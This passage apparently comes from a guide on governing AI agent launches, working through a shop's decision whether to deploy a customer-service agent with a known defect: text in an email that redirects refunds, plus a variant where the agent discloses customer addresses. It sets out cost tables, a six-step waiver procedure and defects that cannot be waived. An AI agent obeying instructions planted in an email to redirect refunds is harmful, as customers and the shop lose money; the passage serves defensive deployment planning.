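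| Option | Certain cost over 14 days | Possible theft over 14 nights |
|---|---|---|
| Delay everything until 12 January | 14 × $600 = $8,400 | None |
| Launch with a waiver | None | $2,240 with the known email, up to $56,000 with a better one |
| Launch on time without the refund tool | 14 × $250 = $3,500 | None through the refund tool |

The lower theft figure assumes that somebody sends the known email 20 times every night, for an expected loss of $160 a night. The higher figure assumes that somebody has an email that always works, for a loss of $4,000 a night, and that nobody notices for two weeks.

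The waiver looks better than a full delay because even two nights of the worst theft would cost $8,000, slightly less than waiting. A team that presents only these two options will usually get its waiver.

Compared with the third option, launching without the refund tool, the waiver saves only $3,500, which is less than the loss from one bad night. The waiver would still be the better choice if the thief had nothing better than the known email. But if there were a one-in-four chance that someone found a reliable email and used it for four nights, the expected loss would be 0.25 × $16,000 = $4,000, and the waiver would be the worse choice. Nobody at the shop can estimate that chance well. The shop should launch without the refund tool, because doing so costs a modest, known amount and makes the estimate unnecessary.

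The smaller version needs its own certificate, so the shop can launch it on 29 December only if the testers included it in the December round. Employees also have to check the original email and order before they issue a refund.

#### When customers bear the loss

If the thief redirects refunds that the shop owes to real customers, and the shop refuses to pay twice, the customers bear the loss. The waiver then costs nothing in the shop's own accounts, even in the worst case, where 280 customers lose $200 each.

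The shop should at least count those losses as its own, so the earlier table applies again. Even that isn't enough, because although the owner may risk the shop's money, the customers haven't agreed to the risk and don't know about it. That rules out a waiver, so the shop can either delay the launch or launch without the refund tool.

Liability law can shift losses back to the company that made the decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should remain responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect them. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability isn't enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned. In the shop's case, few customers would sue over $200, so the threat of a lawsuit would hardly affect its decision.

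The answer changes again if the open defect is the disclosed address. Removing the refund tool wouldn't help, because the agent gets the address from the order lookup and discloses it in its reply. The shop would have to limit the agent to drafting replies and have an employee read each one before it goes out. If that reduces the daily saving by $400, it costs $5,600 over two weeks. If the staff are too busy in the last week of December to read the drafts properly, the shop should wait, because no sum in the table could account for the harm if a customer's violent former partner found out where she lives.

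### A waiver procedure

A waiver should be harder to get than a certificate, because it allows an agent to go live with a defect that everyone knows about. The shop's procedure has six steps:

1. **Check that the defect can be waived.** Some can't, whoever asks.
2. **Rule out a smaller launch.** The team explains why removing a permission wouldn't be enough.
3. **Write down the case.** The document describes the defect, the largest plausible loss and who would bear it. The tester adds any objection in their own words.
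4. **Test the temporary safeguards.** A limit that somebody plans to add next week doesn't count.
5. **Get an independent signature.** The signatory talks to the tester without the building team present.
6. **Set an expiry date.** A waiver lasts at most 14 days, and the shop can renew it once.

The signatory can't belong to the building team or have a bonus that depends on the launch. The head of finance is also a poor choice because they already certify the agent and settle disputed grades. Critics dislike that AIUC combines such roles. The shop asks its outside director, who has no part in running the business, to sign. When the argument for going ahead is weaker, the signatory should be further from the project. Anthropic applies a similar principle when it requires its board and trust to approve a decision that relies heavily on comparison with competitors.

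Talking privately with the tester takes 15 minutes and may be the most useful step. A tester who feels an agent is slightly off is unlikely to press the point in a meeting about launch-day advertising.

For the redirected refund, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Defect | Text in an email redirects a refund (high, lowered from critical on 18 December) |
| Version | 1.2 |
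| Who bears the loss | The shop, which will pay any affected customer in full within a day |
| Largest plausible loss | $4,000 a night |
| Temporary safeguards | The nightly limit of 20 requests, and a check each morning of every refund that didn't go to the original card |
| Why a smaller launch won't do | To be completed |
| Tester's objection | "I found this email in two days. Somebody else can find a better one." |
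| Expiry | 12 January 2027 |

The team can't complete the sixth field, because a smaller launch would do perfectly well. The director therefore refuses to sign.

If the director did sign the waiver, the credential service would read it along with the list of defects and automatically stop issuing credentials for the refund tool when the waiver expired. A new version would need a new waiver, but the register would count that waiver as a renewal if the defect were the same.

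Nobody at the shop, including the owner, may waive:

- a critical defect
- a defect whose harm falls on customers or other people who haven't agreed to it, unless the shop can and will make it good in full
- missing evidence, such as an untested required cell
- a fault in the logs, the off switch or the gate itself
- a breach of the law

This leaves few defects to waive, mostly those that could cost the shop a limited amount of its own money. The outside director reviews the register every quarter. If a defect appears in it twice, the shop removes the permission that makes the defect dangerous until the developers have fixed it.
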